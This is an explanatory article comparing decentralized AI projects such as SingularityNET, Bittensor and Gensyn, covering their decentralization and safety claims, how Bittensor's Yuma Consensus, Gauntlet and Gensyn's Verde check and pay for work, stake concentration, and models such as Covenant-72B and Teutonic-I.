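# SingularityNET, Bittensor, Gensyn and other decentralized AI projects compared

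## The projects and what they claim for decentralization

Decentralized AI is artificial intelligence that many independent parties build or run under shared rules, usually using a blockchain. Ordinarily, one company owns or rents the chips, trains the model and decides who may use it. Since 2017, several cryptocurrency projects have tried to replace that company with an open network whose members earn the network's own currency by supplying computing power, models or judgements of quality. SingularityNET, Bittensor and Gensyn are among the best known. Their founders all think that a few large companies control too much of AI, but they differ considerably over which problems an open network would fix. Only the SingularityNET camp, led by Ben Goertzel, has made a sustained argument that such a network would make advanced AI safer.

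### Some vocabulary

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in parallel, designed so that no single computer can rewrite it. Bitcoin's blockchain records payments, and later blockchains also hold small programs that move money automatically when set conditions are met. A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. These projects use tokens to pay for work, reward participants and sometimes count votes. Stake means tokens that a participant locks up in exchange for influence or rewards. In some designs, a participant who cheats forfeits them. A network is permissionless if anyone who meets the technical requirements can join without being on an approved list.

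An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers little by little using a great many examples. It normally happens inside a data center because the chips must constantly exchange results. Gensyn's *GPT@home*, an essay on moving training onto the internet, illustrates the difficulty with several machines that each train a copy of a model with one billion parameters. Each machine must share about 2 gigabytes after every step, which takes at least 16 seconds over a one-gigabit connection. The largest models have hundreds of times as many parameters.

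### Three things "decentralized" can mean

People who call an AI project decentralized may mean that its computing is spread out, that anyone can take part, or that no single party can change the rules. A project can have one of these properties without the others.

Even when training is spread across distant data centers, one company may still own the model. Large companies also want to train this way, and Google's researchers devised some of the best methods for it, as Gensyn acknowledges in its essay.

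Open participation is also a separate property. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins fold, used about 2 million devices during the COVID pandemic. Anyone could lend a computer, but the researchers chose what it computed. Several of the early language models trained over the internet used machines that were far apart, but the organizers admitted only participants they had approved.

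Control of the rules is the hardest of the three to judge from outside, because thousands of people may run a network's software while a handful write the updates or hold most of the stake. Bittensor (2023), a set of slides, states under the heading "Sudo Decentralization" (sudo is the command that gives a computer's administrator full powers) that the Opentensor Foundation, the body behind the network, aimed to "slowly release control" as the network matured. Outsiders could already join and earn tokens, but the founders' foundation still controlled the rules.

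The founders' arguments rely on different meanings of "decentralization." Cheap computing depends on using scattered machines, and wide access depends on letting strangers join. The promise that no company or government will capture advanced AI depends on dispersed control, and neither scattered machines nor open membership can substitute for that.

### Who they are and how far they have got

Goertzel, a mathematician by training who has worked for decades on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at the human level and beyond), founded SingularityNET in 2017. It runs a marketplace where developers offer AI services and customers pay for them in tokens. In 2024 SingularityNET agreed to merge its token with those of Fetch.ai, which builds software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a market for data. They formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance,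 which has since partly broken up. Two other technologies matter to Goertzel's argument: Hyperon, a software framework meant to grow into an AGI, and ASI:Chain, a new blockchain meant to run Hyperon across many owners' machines. Hyperon is available as an early release. ASI:Chain had reached only a developers' trial version when Goertzel discussed it in DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, and in 2026 he was still describing it as coming soon.

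Jacob Steeves and Ala Shaabana founded Bittensor in 2019. It pays for machine intelligence itself, in a token called TAO. The network consists of subnets, which are separate markets, each with its own task and scoring rules. Participants called miners do the work, and others called validators score it. The 2023 slides promised subnets for collecting data, training models and predicting the stock market. Fortune (2024) put the market value of TAO at about $3.7 billion in April of that year, just after the large exchange Binance listed it, and reported that venture capital firms had bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth. Of the three projects, Bittensor has the longest record of paying strangers for AI work on a live network. Participants on one subnet have trained a 72-billion-parameter language model.

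Ben Fielding and Harry Grieve founded Gensyn in 2020. Wilser (2025), writing for CoinDesk, traces the idea to Fielding's time in academic research, when he had too little computing power to run all the experiments he wanted to propose. Fielding reasoned that if computing power was a hard limit in universities, it would be a hard limit everywhere once AI went mainstream. Gensyn set out to be a market for computing power. In March 2025 it opened a testnet (a trial network whose tokens have no value), where it ran RL Swarm, in which machines across the internet improved models together.

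Gensyn is best known for the idea of pooled training, but for now it mostly runs a prediction market, along with tools for checking that an AI model produced a given output. According to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* (2026), the company raised over $80 million, opened its full network on April 22, 2026 and issued its token a week later. The first product on that network is Delphi, a site where people bet on the answers to questions and an AI model settles the bets. Gensyn's launch announcement presented Delphi as decentralized because no single entity controls a market once it is live. Gensyn's *Overview* of the testnet lists RL Swarm as paused, and its *Welcome* page for developers lists it in an archive, noting that no official swarms are running.

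Three other groups train models over the internet. Prime Intellect combines a market for computing power with a plan to give contributors a share in the resulting models, and has trained a 10-billion-parameter model across five countries, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect Hybrid Cloud and Protocol*. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the group's Psyche system, which spreads training over underused hardware and coordinates it on the existing Solana blockchain. Pluralis, researcher Alexander Long's company, wants models that a network of contributors trains and owns. None of these three seems to have its own traded token, while Bittensor and Gensyn each have one and SingularityNET shares one with its alliance.

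### The case from cost, access and ownership

Bittensor makes an economic case for decentralization. In the network's white paper, *Bittensor*, Rao observes that AI researchers judge models on narrow standard tests and reward only the top performer. A model that is second best overall but unusually good at some small thing earns its maker nothing, and an engineer working alone has no way to sell it. Effort therefore flows to the organizations that can afford the biggest model, and they end up controlling access to the best AI. Markets for other commodities deal with this problem by paying small producers for small contributions that somebody values. Rao proposes a similar market for machine intelligence, in which AI systems score one another's usefulness, a blockchain records the scores, and high scorers receive newly issued tokens. Steeves, Shaabana and colleagues make the case again under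 the founders' own names in *Incentivizing Intelligence*, using financial markets as the template.

The strongest version of this claim is about discovery. No committee knows in advance which kinds of machine intelligence will turn out to be useful, and a market can support many unusual ones at once, while a leaderboard supports only one. The claim does not extend to safety, since even an honestly scored market could pay very well for a dangerous model. Rao's main concern is collusion, in which participants vote for each other and collect rewards without producing anything of value. Rao's scheme is meant to protect the payment system from this as long as the colluders have less than half the stake.

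Steeves's public statements are consistent with this. He told Fortune that the rise of centralized tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta had validated the project. *Incentivizing Collaborative AI*, the abstract of his talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, mentions a demand for "scalable, efficient, and ethical AI solutions", but it proposes to meet that demand by drawing good contributions from diverse sources, and the word "ethical" alone is too little to count as a safety claim.

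Gensyn initially argued that decentralization would make AI training cheaper. Its *Litepaper* (2022) noted that Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, was about to stop paying miners to run graphics chips, which could also train AI. These miners were used to earning $0.20 to $0.35 an hour, so Gensyn projected that it could offer the equivalent of a then-standard Nvidia chip for about $0.40 an hour, 80% below Amazon's on-demand price. Gensyn now marks the whole document as out of date.

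*GPT@home* argues more broadly that training the best models now costs so much that only a handful of companies can try. This leaves them in control of AI and slows research, since outsiders with good ideas cannot test them at scale. The essay suggests that paying people in tokens might attract the computing power that volunteer projects never could. By its figures, Bitcoin miners use about 150 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly a hundred times what the largest AI cluster then planned would have used. Bitcoin's specialized chips cannot train a model, however, so the comparison shows that payment can attract a lot of hardware but gives little evidence of how much would be useful for AI. The essay concedes that not all computing is interchangeable. Fielding and Grieve make a similar argument for open infrastructure on a podcast from a16z crypto, whose parent firm is one of Gensyn's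 investors.

The promised benefits are lower cost, open access, shared ownership and less concentrated power. Gensyn does not claim in its essay that the resulting AI would be safer. Such a claim would be in tension with the neutrality it promotes, which would let users train whatever models they prefer.

Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, states Pluralis's goal more bluntly, as an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" rival to the few companies that supply the leading models. Long argues that price hardly matters because users flock to the best model and a network could in principle assemble more computing power than any company. Long lists add-ons that alter the safety settings chosen by a model's designers among the smaller products that might sustain such a network in the meantime. Long expects decentralized training to change AI safety research considerably but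 leaves the effect on safety itself to later posts. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds decentralized training technically feasible even for the largest models, but considers it unlikely that decentralized developers will gather the computing power this requires this decade.

### Goertzel's case for safety

In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, Goertzel shares the complaint about concentration and explains it with a theory from Per Molander's book *The Anatomy of Inequality*. When bets are repeated, whoever can absorb occasional losses can take the better gambles, so a small lucky lead compounds until one player owns nearly everything. Goertzel thinks this is how a few advertising companies came to dominate AI research, and that if AGI arrives under those conditions, it will serve the narrow aims of whoever owns it. He wants a vast number of people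 to control it democratically, and considers this the best chance of getting AGI that develops in cooperation with humanity.

He is as worried about states as about companies. The abstract of his SoCal Linux Expo talk, *The Path to Robust deAGI*, promises an ecosystem that can keep any single corporation or state from capturing AGI, with safety built into its structure rather than added later. He also told DL News that if the decisive advances happen on a network that, like the internet and Linux, belongs to nobody, political leaders will find it harder to present AI as a race that one country must win.

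In that interview, Goertzel says the network itself would be kept safe through verification and governance. Programs on ASI:Chain would be written in a language called MeTTa and translated into a stricter form, MeTTa-IL, whose meaning is unambiguous, so people could establish what a program will and will not do before it runs. Governance would guard against later tampering. Time locks delay approved changes so that others can notice and object before they take effect, and token holders elect the operators who confirm transactions. Goertzel calls these elections democratic, though in systems of this type votes normally count in proportion to tokens held.

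The claim in the interview concerns checkable properties of particular programs, not a mathematical guarantee that AGI will be safe. In May 2024, Goertzel published an essay titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

Goertzel made his fullest argument in 2026 in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, a reply to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic wanted the world to keep open the option of slowing AI down, while OpenAI wanted the United States to stay ahead and build up its defenses. Goertzel sets the modest target of an AGI that never destroys or gravely harms humanity, even if it does not share all human values. He says that whether an open or a closed approach is more likely to achieve this depends on seven conditions, and claims that Hyperon running on ASI:Chain does well on most of them.

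Goertzel argues that if the first AGI needs an enormous data center, governments can find and limit it, so keeping AGI locked down is a real option. But he expects Hyperon to run on ordinary scattered machines, in which case nobody can lock it down and the only choice left is which kind of open system to have. He wants one whose workings people can inspect. Hyperon combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning, and a person can read its chains of inference in a way that nobody can yet read a large language model. Inspection would also make self-improvement less alarming, whatever its speed, because observers could follow each gain in ability.

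Another danger is that someone could copy the system and misuse it. Goertzel grants that this is a serious problem for open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a user can train the safeguards away. He replies that Hyperon's intelligence would lie largely in its network's constantly updated shared picture of the world and its market of cooperating agents, each with a reputation and a stake. Someone who stole the code would leave most of that behind. He argues that the network would pull further ahead of any stolen copy as more people took part, and that its many members could watch for attacks and repair the damage together. Since they would also govern it jointly, he argues, its aims should be closer to the general welfare than those of a company seeking profit or a state seeking dominance.

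Goertzel's argument depends heavily on the predictions that AGI will not need giant data centers and that a copy cut off from the network will be much weaker. Neither describes the leading AI of 2026, which is developed in giant data centers and, where its developers publish the weights, works perfectly well for anyone who downloads it. The argument also does not support decentralized AI in general, because a permissionless network that trains ordinary neural models and publishes them could easily produce an "uncoordinated swarm of black-box open weights", which Goertzel names as one of the outcomes to avoid.

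Goertzel wrote in the earlier column that decentralization is "not intrinsically a good thing", and he repeats in the 2026 essay that it is not automatically safe. He warns that a group with a brief lead in a single field, such as engineered viruses, might do irreversible harm even if the larger network was doing well, and that a determined state might rebuild enough of the network's advantage for itself. He also acknowledges that the richest token holders can capture a system that weights votes by stake. ASI:Chain plans to address this by weighting votes by reputation and setting constitutional limits on what the members may decide, though Goertzel calls the resulting form of government "a design goal, not a guarantee".

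## How each network assigns, checks and pays for work

A company that trains a model can inspect its own machines and dismiss people who do bad work. An open network pays strangers, many of them anonymous, and some will try to collect the money without doing anything useful, so the network needs a way to check their work. SingularityNET lets customers judge quality, while Bittensor uses a vote weighted by stake. Gensyn has tried to avoid judging quality and checks only whether a machine carried out the exact calculation the customer ordered.

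### SingularityNET: the customer decides

Suppose a small firm wants a service that summarizes legal documents, and a developer sells one on SingularityNET. According to SingularityNET's code repository, the developer lists the service in a registry on the blockchain, which customers can search by organization, name or tag. The firm deposits tokens in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, and uses them to open a payment channel to the developer. After the channel expires, the firm can take back any tokens the developer has not claimed.

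The firm's document goes first to a daemon, a small program that the developer runs beside the service. SingularityNET's *snet-daemon* describes it as an adapter, which means the service doesn't have to deal with a blockchain. The daemon confirms that the request is valid and passes it to the service. The firm receives its summary, the developer claims the payment, and the firm can leave a rating for later customers.

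The software in this sequence checks the payment but not the summary. It protects the developer from customers who cannot pay, and the firm from a developer who takes more than the agreed sum. A firm that receives a useless summary has still paid for it, and its main remedy is to buy elsewhere next time. People buy much ordinary software on these terms. The terms work well enough when customers can recognize a bad answer, but much less well when they cannot, as with a translation into a language they don't read.

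Goertzel's planned blockchain, ASI:Chain, would add checks on programs before they run. Developers would write in MeTTa, and the system would translate their programs into MeTTa-IL, a stricter language exact enough for mathematical proof. A developer might then prove to customers that a software agent can never spend more than its owner allows. But a proof about the code alone cannot establish that a legal summary is accurate, because that depends on the document and on what the reader needs from it. For such qualities, Goertzel's design relies on the agents' reputations and stakes, so somebody still has to judge their work.

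### Bittensor: validators vote

Most of the money on Bittensor comes from newly issued tokens, so the network cannot rely on paying customers to reject bad work. It issues about 3,600 TAO a day, worth roughly $1.2 million at the March 2026 price (Maymin, 2026, *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*). Each subnet's owner defines the task and how validators score miners. By default, the owner receives 18% of the subnet's rewards, miners receive 41%, and validators and the people who lend them stake receive 41%, according to Bittensor's *Emissions*.

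Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains why combining validators' scores is difficult. A storage network can count gigabytes, but honest validators scoring generated text may ask different questions and reach different scores. These differences can make a group of dishonest validators hard to detect.

Yuma Consensus, the procedure that combines the scores, caps the scores given to each miner. The cap is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded, which is a median weighted by stake. The software then multiplies each resulting score by the stake of the validator who gave it and adds up the results for each miner. Miners receive pay in proportion to their totals.

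In the example below, miners A and B do useful work and miner C does nothing. The honest validators all give the same scores, and one dishonest validator gives everything to C.

| | Miner A | Miner B | Miner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest validators' scores | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dishonest validator's scores | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ceiling if the dishonest validator has 25% of stake | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Resulting share of miners' pay | 60% | 40% | 0% |
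| Ceiling if the dishonest validator has 60% of stake | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Resulting share of miners' pay | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A plain stake-weighted average would have given C 25% of the pay in one case and 60% in the other. Under the ceiling, a dishonest group gets nothing if it is in the minority but can take all the pay if it is in the majority.

The same rule governs validators' pay. Validators gradually build up a claim on the rewards of the miners they score well, which favors those who spot a good miner early. By default, any part of a score above the ceiling adds nothing to the claim. The dishonest validator with 25% of the stake would soon earn nothing either. If it held 60%, the honest validators would lose their income instead. A validator can also stay close to the consensus by copying other validators' scores without testing any miners.

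Like Rao's original scheme, the procedure works only if honest participants hold most of the stake. Bittensor's simulations of networks with 512 participants suggest that even an honest majority may not be enough. When validators' scores agreed closely, honest validators with 60% of the stake kept that share only if honest miners supplied at least 60% of the subnet's real value. The threshold rose to 73% when scores varied widely, because manipulation is easier to hide among varied scores.

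### Who held the stake

The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025). Lui and Sun both work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company. They collected 6.66 million daily records of stake, rewards and performance from all 64 subnets then active. The records cover about 121,600 wallets from March 2023 to February 2025.

One study of Bittensor found that the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake in the median subnet, and less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of wallets could have formed a majority. Stake was less concentrated on average in larger and older subnets, though a few big holders still dominated some of the large ones.

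The 90% figure somewhat overstates how concentrated control of the vote is, because most of the wallets belong to miners, who do not need stake to do their work. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. A validator's stake also includes tokens that other people have lent and can move elsewhere. But one person can own several wallets, so a majority may require fewer people than wallets. Even with these corrections, the honest majority that Yuma Consensus requires depended on a handful of participants being honest in many subnets.

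Lui and Sun also conclude that Bittensor rewards stake much more than performance. Miners' rewards correlated at 0.5 to 0.8 with their stake but only 0.1 to 0.3 with their performance. Validators' rewards correlated at 0.8 to 0.95 with stake and about 0.5 with performance.

For miners, this conclusion is weaker than it looks because performance was measured by a "trust" score, which Bittensor defines as the fraction of a miner's total that remains after clipping. If every validator gives a miner a score of 0.01, nothing is clipped, so the miner has perfect trust but earns almost nothing. Trust measures agreement about a miner, so it could correlate weakly with pay even if pay followed quality exactly. The formula for miners' pay also includes the validators' stake but not the miner's own. Maymin notes that miners often put their earnings back into stake, so the correlation between stake and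 pay is probably due in part to well-paid miners becoming large holders.

Lui and Sun propose reducing concentration by ignoring any stake above the level of the 88th-percentile wallet. In their data, this cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But a large holder could get around it by splitting the stake among many wallets.

### The 2025 redesign

Lui and Sun's records end on February 12, 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new TAO among the subnets. Until then, the 64 validators with the most stake voted on each subnet's share. In its guide to the change, Bittensor described this as a "fundamentally centralizing role".

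The redesign, known as Dynamic TAO, let a market make this decision. Each subnet now has its own token, which people buy with TAO from an automated pool. In the original version, the pool kept the product of its two reserves constant, and the price was the ratio between them. If a pool contains 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, each token costs 0.1 TAO. A buyer who spends 100 TAO gets about 909 tokens, and the price rises to 0.121 TAO. A subnet's share of all new TAO depended on how its token's price compared with those of other subnets' tokens.

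A subnet's income thus came to depend on what investors thought its token would be worth. Investors may consider the quality of a subnet's work, but they also respond to many other things. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, describes a feedback loop in which subnets that attract money receive more new TAO. Over 13 months, the tokens of the smallest third of subnets outperformed those of the largest third by about 1% a day. Maymin attributes much of this to arithmetic, since the same reinvested reward moves the price further in a small pool. When Bittensor halved the supply of new TAO in December 2025, the gap fell from 1.17% to 0.51% a day, much as one would expect from this explanation. At least some of the price movement was therefore unrelated to the quality of the subnets' work.

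In November 2025, Bittensor began to divide new TAO among subnets according to how much TAO people were moving into or out of each one. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) explains that a subnet could increase its share by not paying its miners, because miners who sell their rewards cause an outflow. On April 16, 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of their miners' rewards, and only 20 were destroying none. According to Bittensor's *Emission*, the network returned to a price-based rule in June 2026 and now reduces a subnet's share in proportion to the miners' pay it withholds. This was the third rule change in 16 months, and participants disagree about who really controls such decisions.

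Yuma Consensus still divides the rewards within each subnet, but the redesign changed how much each validator's vote counts. A validator's weight is now its stake in the subnet's own token plus 18% of its TAO stake, so ownership of each subnet's token matters more. Nobody seems to have repeated Lui and Sun's measurements under these rules, and Bittensor has stopped computing the trust score for miners. The nearest substitute is Gaspar's figures from spring 2026. Only about 21% of TAO was in subnets, and in many subnets the top 20 to 50 holders owned most of the tokens in circulation. Gaspar owns a business that analyzes Bittensor and profits from interest in it, which makes these unflattering figures more believable.

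### Gauntlet: scoring contributions to a shared model

Yuma Consensus only combines the scores that validators produce. The subnet's owner designs the scoring method, and a poor method pays for the wrong things even if everyone is honest. Subnet 9, which rewarded miners for training language models, originally gave the whole reward to the miner with the best model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that this encouraged miners to hoard their models. It presents a replacement in which miners train a single model together.

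Joint training is a harder problem because validators must work out how much each participant has contributed. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gauntlet, which does this for another Bittensor subnet. In each round, participants train their own copies of the model and upload their proposed changes. A validator measures the model's loss (its error in predicting a sample of text), then applies a scaled-down version of one participant's change and measures the loss again. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the change scores 0.003.

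These scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator has time to test only a few participants in each round. It therefore ranks those it tested and updates a long-term rating for each, like a chess rating.

Everyone can see the uploads, so a lazy participant could copy someone else's. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each participant a different portion of the training text. The validator compares how much a change improves the model on the assigned portion and on other text. Real training usually helps more on the text the participant used, so a copied change should show no such advantage on average. Gauntlet multiplies the result of this comparison by the long-term rating, which leaves a persistent copier with a score close to zero.

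Tests that need less computation catch participants who upload late, use the wrong format or are out of sync with the shared model. Pay rises with the square of the score, so somebody with ten chips earns more by entering one strong contribution than ten weak ones. The software adds only the top contributors' changes to the model, and rescales them so that no single large change can overwhelm the others.

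Lidin and colleagues tested the rating in simulations. A participant who trained on twice as much text clearly outscored the standard one, and a participant three steps behind quickly lost ground. They then used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, paying participants in real tokens. For the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than in a conventional run with the same number of machines, which suggests that the payments led participants to do extra work. The Covenant-72B run later used the same method on a much larger model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, about 24 participants submitted changes in each round and Gauntlet accepted about 17.

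Of the methods in use on these networks, Gauntlet comes closest to measuring whether work is good, because it tests each contribution's effect on the model. But it measures only how well the model predicts ordinary text, so a change that improved prediction while planting a hidden flaw could pass. The 2025 paper acknowledges that some malicious participants may escape detection. The system was also partly centralized, because the validator with the most stake supplied the list of accepted contributors and all uploads passed through a commercial cloud service.

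### Gensyn: recomputing a single step

Gauntlet lets people train however they like, as long as the model improves. Gensyn fixes every detail of the training in advance and checks only whether the machine followed instructions. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a customer who gives the same job to at least two providers and accepts the results if they match. Otherwise, a referee with little computing power has to find out who is wrong without repeating the whole job.

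The method finds the step at which two providers diverged, which must exist if they started from the same model and finished with different ones. Suppose the training had 10,000 steps. Each provider can send the referee a fingerprint of its model at step 5,000, a short code that changes if any of the model's numbers change. If the fingerprints differ, the models had already diverged, and otherwise they diverged later. Either way, the referee can rule out half the steps. Repeating this about 14 times isolates one step, since 2 to the power of 14 is 16,384. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum worked out this kind of search for ordinary programs in 2013. Verde speeds it up by having the providers send many fingerprints at once. With 100 evenly spaced fingerprints per round, two rounds are enough for 10,000 steps.

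Even one training step is too much work for a referee with little computing power, so Verde continues the search among the smaller operations that make up the step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The referee finds the first operation where the providers report different outputs from the same inputs, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

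The scheme fails if machines that do the same work correctly can get different results, and ordinarily they do. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition affects the result. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01. Different chips add in different orders, and over thousands of training steps the discrepancies spread through the whole model. Gensyn therefore wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes every chip add in the same order.

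This uniformity slows the chips down. Training a model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on a powerful data-center chip and 374% longer on an older, cheaper one. The customer must also pay at least two providers for the same job. Arun and colleagues still put the total cost at less than ten times that of doing the work once, compared with at least 10,000 times for a full cryptographic proof.

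Verde needs at least one honest provider, because no dispute arises if they all collude on the same wrong answer. RepOps worked only when each provider used a single chip, whereas large models need many chips working together. The paper also doesn't settle how providers would be paid, which it leaves to future work, so it offers a way to check work but not yet a complete market.

Within these limits, Verde gives a much firmer guarantee than a vote or a customer's rating. It would expose a provider who cut the training short or secretly added harmful data. But it proves only that the provider did the work as specified, so a provider who follows a customer's instructions will pass every check even if those instructions produce a bad or dangerous model.

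## What the networks have computed and built

Bittensor is the only one of the three main networks whose participants have taken a new large language model through pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. SingularityNET and its allies have mostly released software and rented out computing power. Gensyn has developed methods for checking work, run a training experiment that it later paused, and opened a betting site. All three have announced more than they have delivered, so the table separates plans from finished work.

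| | Trained models | Software and products | Rented computing | Announced, not yet delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bittensor | Covenant-72B, Teutonic-I, some smaller models | Training methods such as SparseLoCo | Several subnets | A trillion-parameter model |
| SingularityNET and allies | ASI:One, a proprietary model from Fetch.ai | Hyperon Alpha 1, a trial version of ASI:Chain | ASI:Cloud | The full ASI:Chain network |
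| Gensyn | RL Swarm experiments, now paused | Verde, RepOps, Delphi | – | A general market for training |

### Covenant-72B

Bittensor's Subnet 3 produced Covenant-72B in March 2026. The company Covenant AI organized the training run, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, not cryptocurrency. Nearly all of the training data was ordinary web text, but the last 14 billion tokens were a richer mixture that included code, mathematics and examples of instructions.

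Each participant held a complete copy of the model on at least eight Nvidia B200 data-center chips. Gauntlet, the scoring system, accepted changes from at most 20 participants per round, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point in the run.

The copies had to stay identical, but sending every parameter over the internet after every step would have taken far too long. Lidin and colleagues avoided this with a method called SparseLoCo. In each round, a participant trains alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes, then calculates how much each parameter has changed. It divides these changes into blocks of 4,096, keeps only the 64 largest in each block, and rounds each of those to one of four values. Each change it keeps is encoded with 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position in the block.

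A block of 4,096 changes would normally take 131,072 bits, at 32 bits each. The compressed block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times less. For the whole model, that reduces an upload from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Since participants exchange changes once every 30 steps, the traffic is roughly 4,400 times lower than if they sent uncompressed changes after every step.

Participants keep a running record of the 98% of changes they don't send, plus any rounding errors, and add 95% of that record to their changes in the next round. A small change that keeps pointing in the same direction eventually grows large enough to send. At the end of the round, everyone downloads the accepted changes, averages them and applies the average, so that all copies match again. This took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time training.

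The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, two for making a prediction and four for working out how to improve it. For Covenant-72B this gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.)

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and Meta's model scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B also scored slightly higher on the easier of two sets of school science questions. Meta's model scored higher on the other five tests, by less than a point on the harder science questions and by about four or five points on HellaSwag (84.3 to 80.6), WinoGrande (80.4 to 75.9) and OpenBookQA (49.4 to 44.0), which test common sense and elementary science.

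Meta had used nearly twice as much compute, so coming this close was an achievement for strangers working over the internet. Still, the comparison somewhat favors Covenant-72B, because its makers had access to better training text than Meta did in 2023. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison inexact. K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in a conventional cluster, is perhaps a fairer comparison. Covenant-72B beat it on three of the seven tests and lost on four.

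### How open the run was

Participants in Covenant-72B did not need approval, but few people could afford to take part. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the miners as using home internet connections, but eight B200s are not home equipment. Renting them cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026, according to Cruz's estimate in *Orion-100B*, an account of a competing Bittensor project. The batch sizes, round times and average number of contributors imply that the run lasted about 80 days, so renting eight B200s throughout would have cost nearly $100,000 at that price. Token rewards could cover this, but only for someone able to pay first and bear the risk that the token's price would fall.

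Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a progress report from the team then running the subnet, gave a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. Partway through training, the team had to extend the schedule because fewer participants than expected were contributing.

Participants depended on one company, the large American internet firm Cloudflare, to exchange their changes. They uploaded their work to storage accounts there, and everyone else downloaded it, so they did not have to connect directly to one another. Another storage provider could probably have done the job, but if Cloudflare had closed the accounts during the run, training would have stopped until the team found a replacement.

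### The trillion-parameter run

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, and Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic. BlockEden.xyz reported that Teutonic had committed to training a model with a trillion parameters in mid-to-late May. TAO Daily, a site that covers Bittensor enthusiastically, quotes Steeves as writing "We are going to train 1 Trillion" in *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, but the article treats this as a long-term target and gives no date.

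The run does not seem to have happened. In April the subnet finished a model with 1 billion parameters and started on one with 3.3 billion, according to TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days*. Its main result came in August, a model whose actual size is 8.6 billion parameters, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the description published with it.

In Teutonic, unlike in Covenant-72B, miners download the current best model, improve it privately with any data and hardware they like, and submit the result as a challenger. Validators test both models on the same passages of text. The challenger wins only if its average error is lower by a set margin, after a statistical allowance for chance. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 contests in 70 days.

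This design removes the communication problem, since the miners' machines never have to exchange changes during training. But each improvement comes from one miner working alone, so the contest loses what made Covenant-72B interesting, which was combining many people's chips to train a model too big for any one of them. At a trillion parameters, every challenger would need access to enough hardware to train the entire model, which would exclude almost everyone.

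Teutonic-I scored 75.3% on MMLU, eight points more than Covenant-72B, with less than an eighth of the parameters. It averaged 62.3% across 11 tests, compared with Covenant-72B's 57.6%. These results would be impressive for an open contest, but they are hard to interpret because the description does not name the 12 datasets in the contest's evaluation mixture or establish whether test questions had leaked into the training text. The published files also lacked the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens and is needed to use the model properly.

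A larger successor, with 110 billion parameters, has had no pre-training and its parameters are still random numbers, according to greyAll's upload of *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. The file sets the model's design, but almost all the expense is still to come.

### Other work on Bittensor

Orion-100B's parameter count is a misleading measure of the size of its training run. Cruz calls it the largest language-model training run ever conducted over the open internet, and its 100 billion parameters did make it a bigger model than Covenant-72B. But it trained on only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth as many, before the team stopped it after about two days to save money. By the same formula as before, it used 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total. The team rented 48 chips in five American data centers, and strangers could not join.

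The run was more promising as a test of the system, which is how Cruz presents it. Each chip held about a sixteenth of the model and passed its intermediate results, compressed to be 64 times smaller, to the next chip. Training ran about 65% as fast as it would on similar chips in one place, and a participant would need only a single older chip, at about $1.25 an hour. If this worked with strangers' machines, it would address the cost of joining far better than Covenant-72B did, but it would need many more machines. The system processed about 9,000 tokens a second, and at that rate Covenant-72B's training text would take nearly four years.

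In the same months, according to Victor in *Bittensor This Week*, the Chutes subnet demonstrated training of a 176-billion-parameter model across four machines connected by the internet, though a demonstration is some way from a finished model. Another subnet also released Quasar-Preview, an 18-billion-parameter model that uses about 2 billion parameters at a time.

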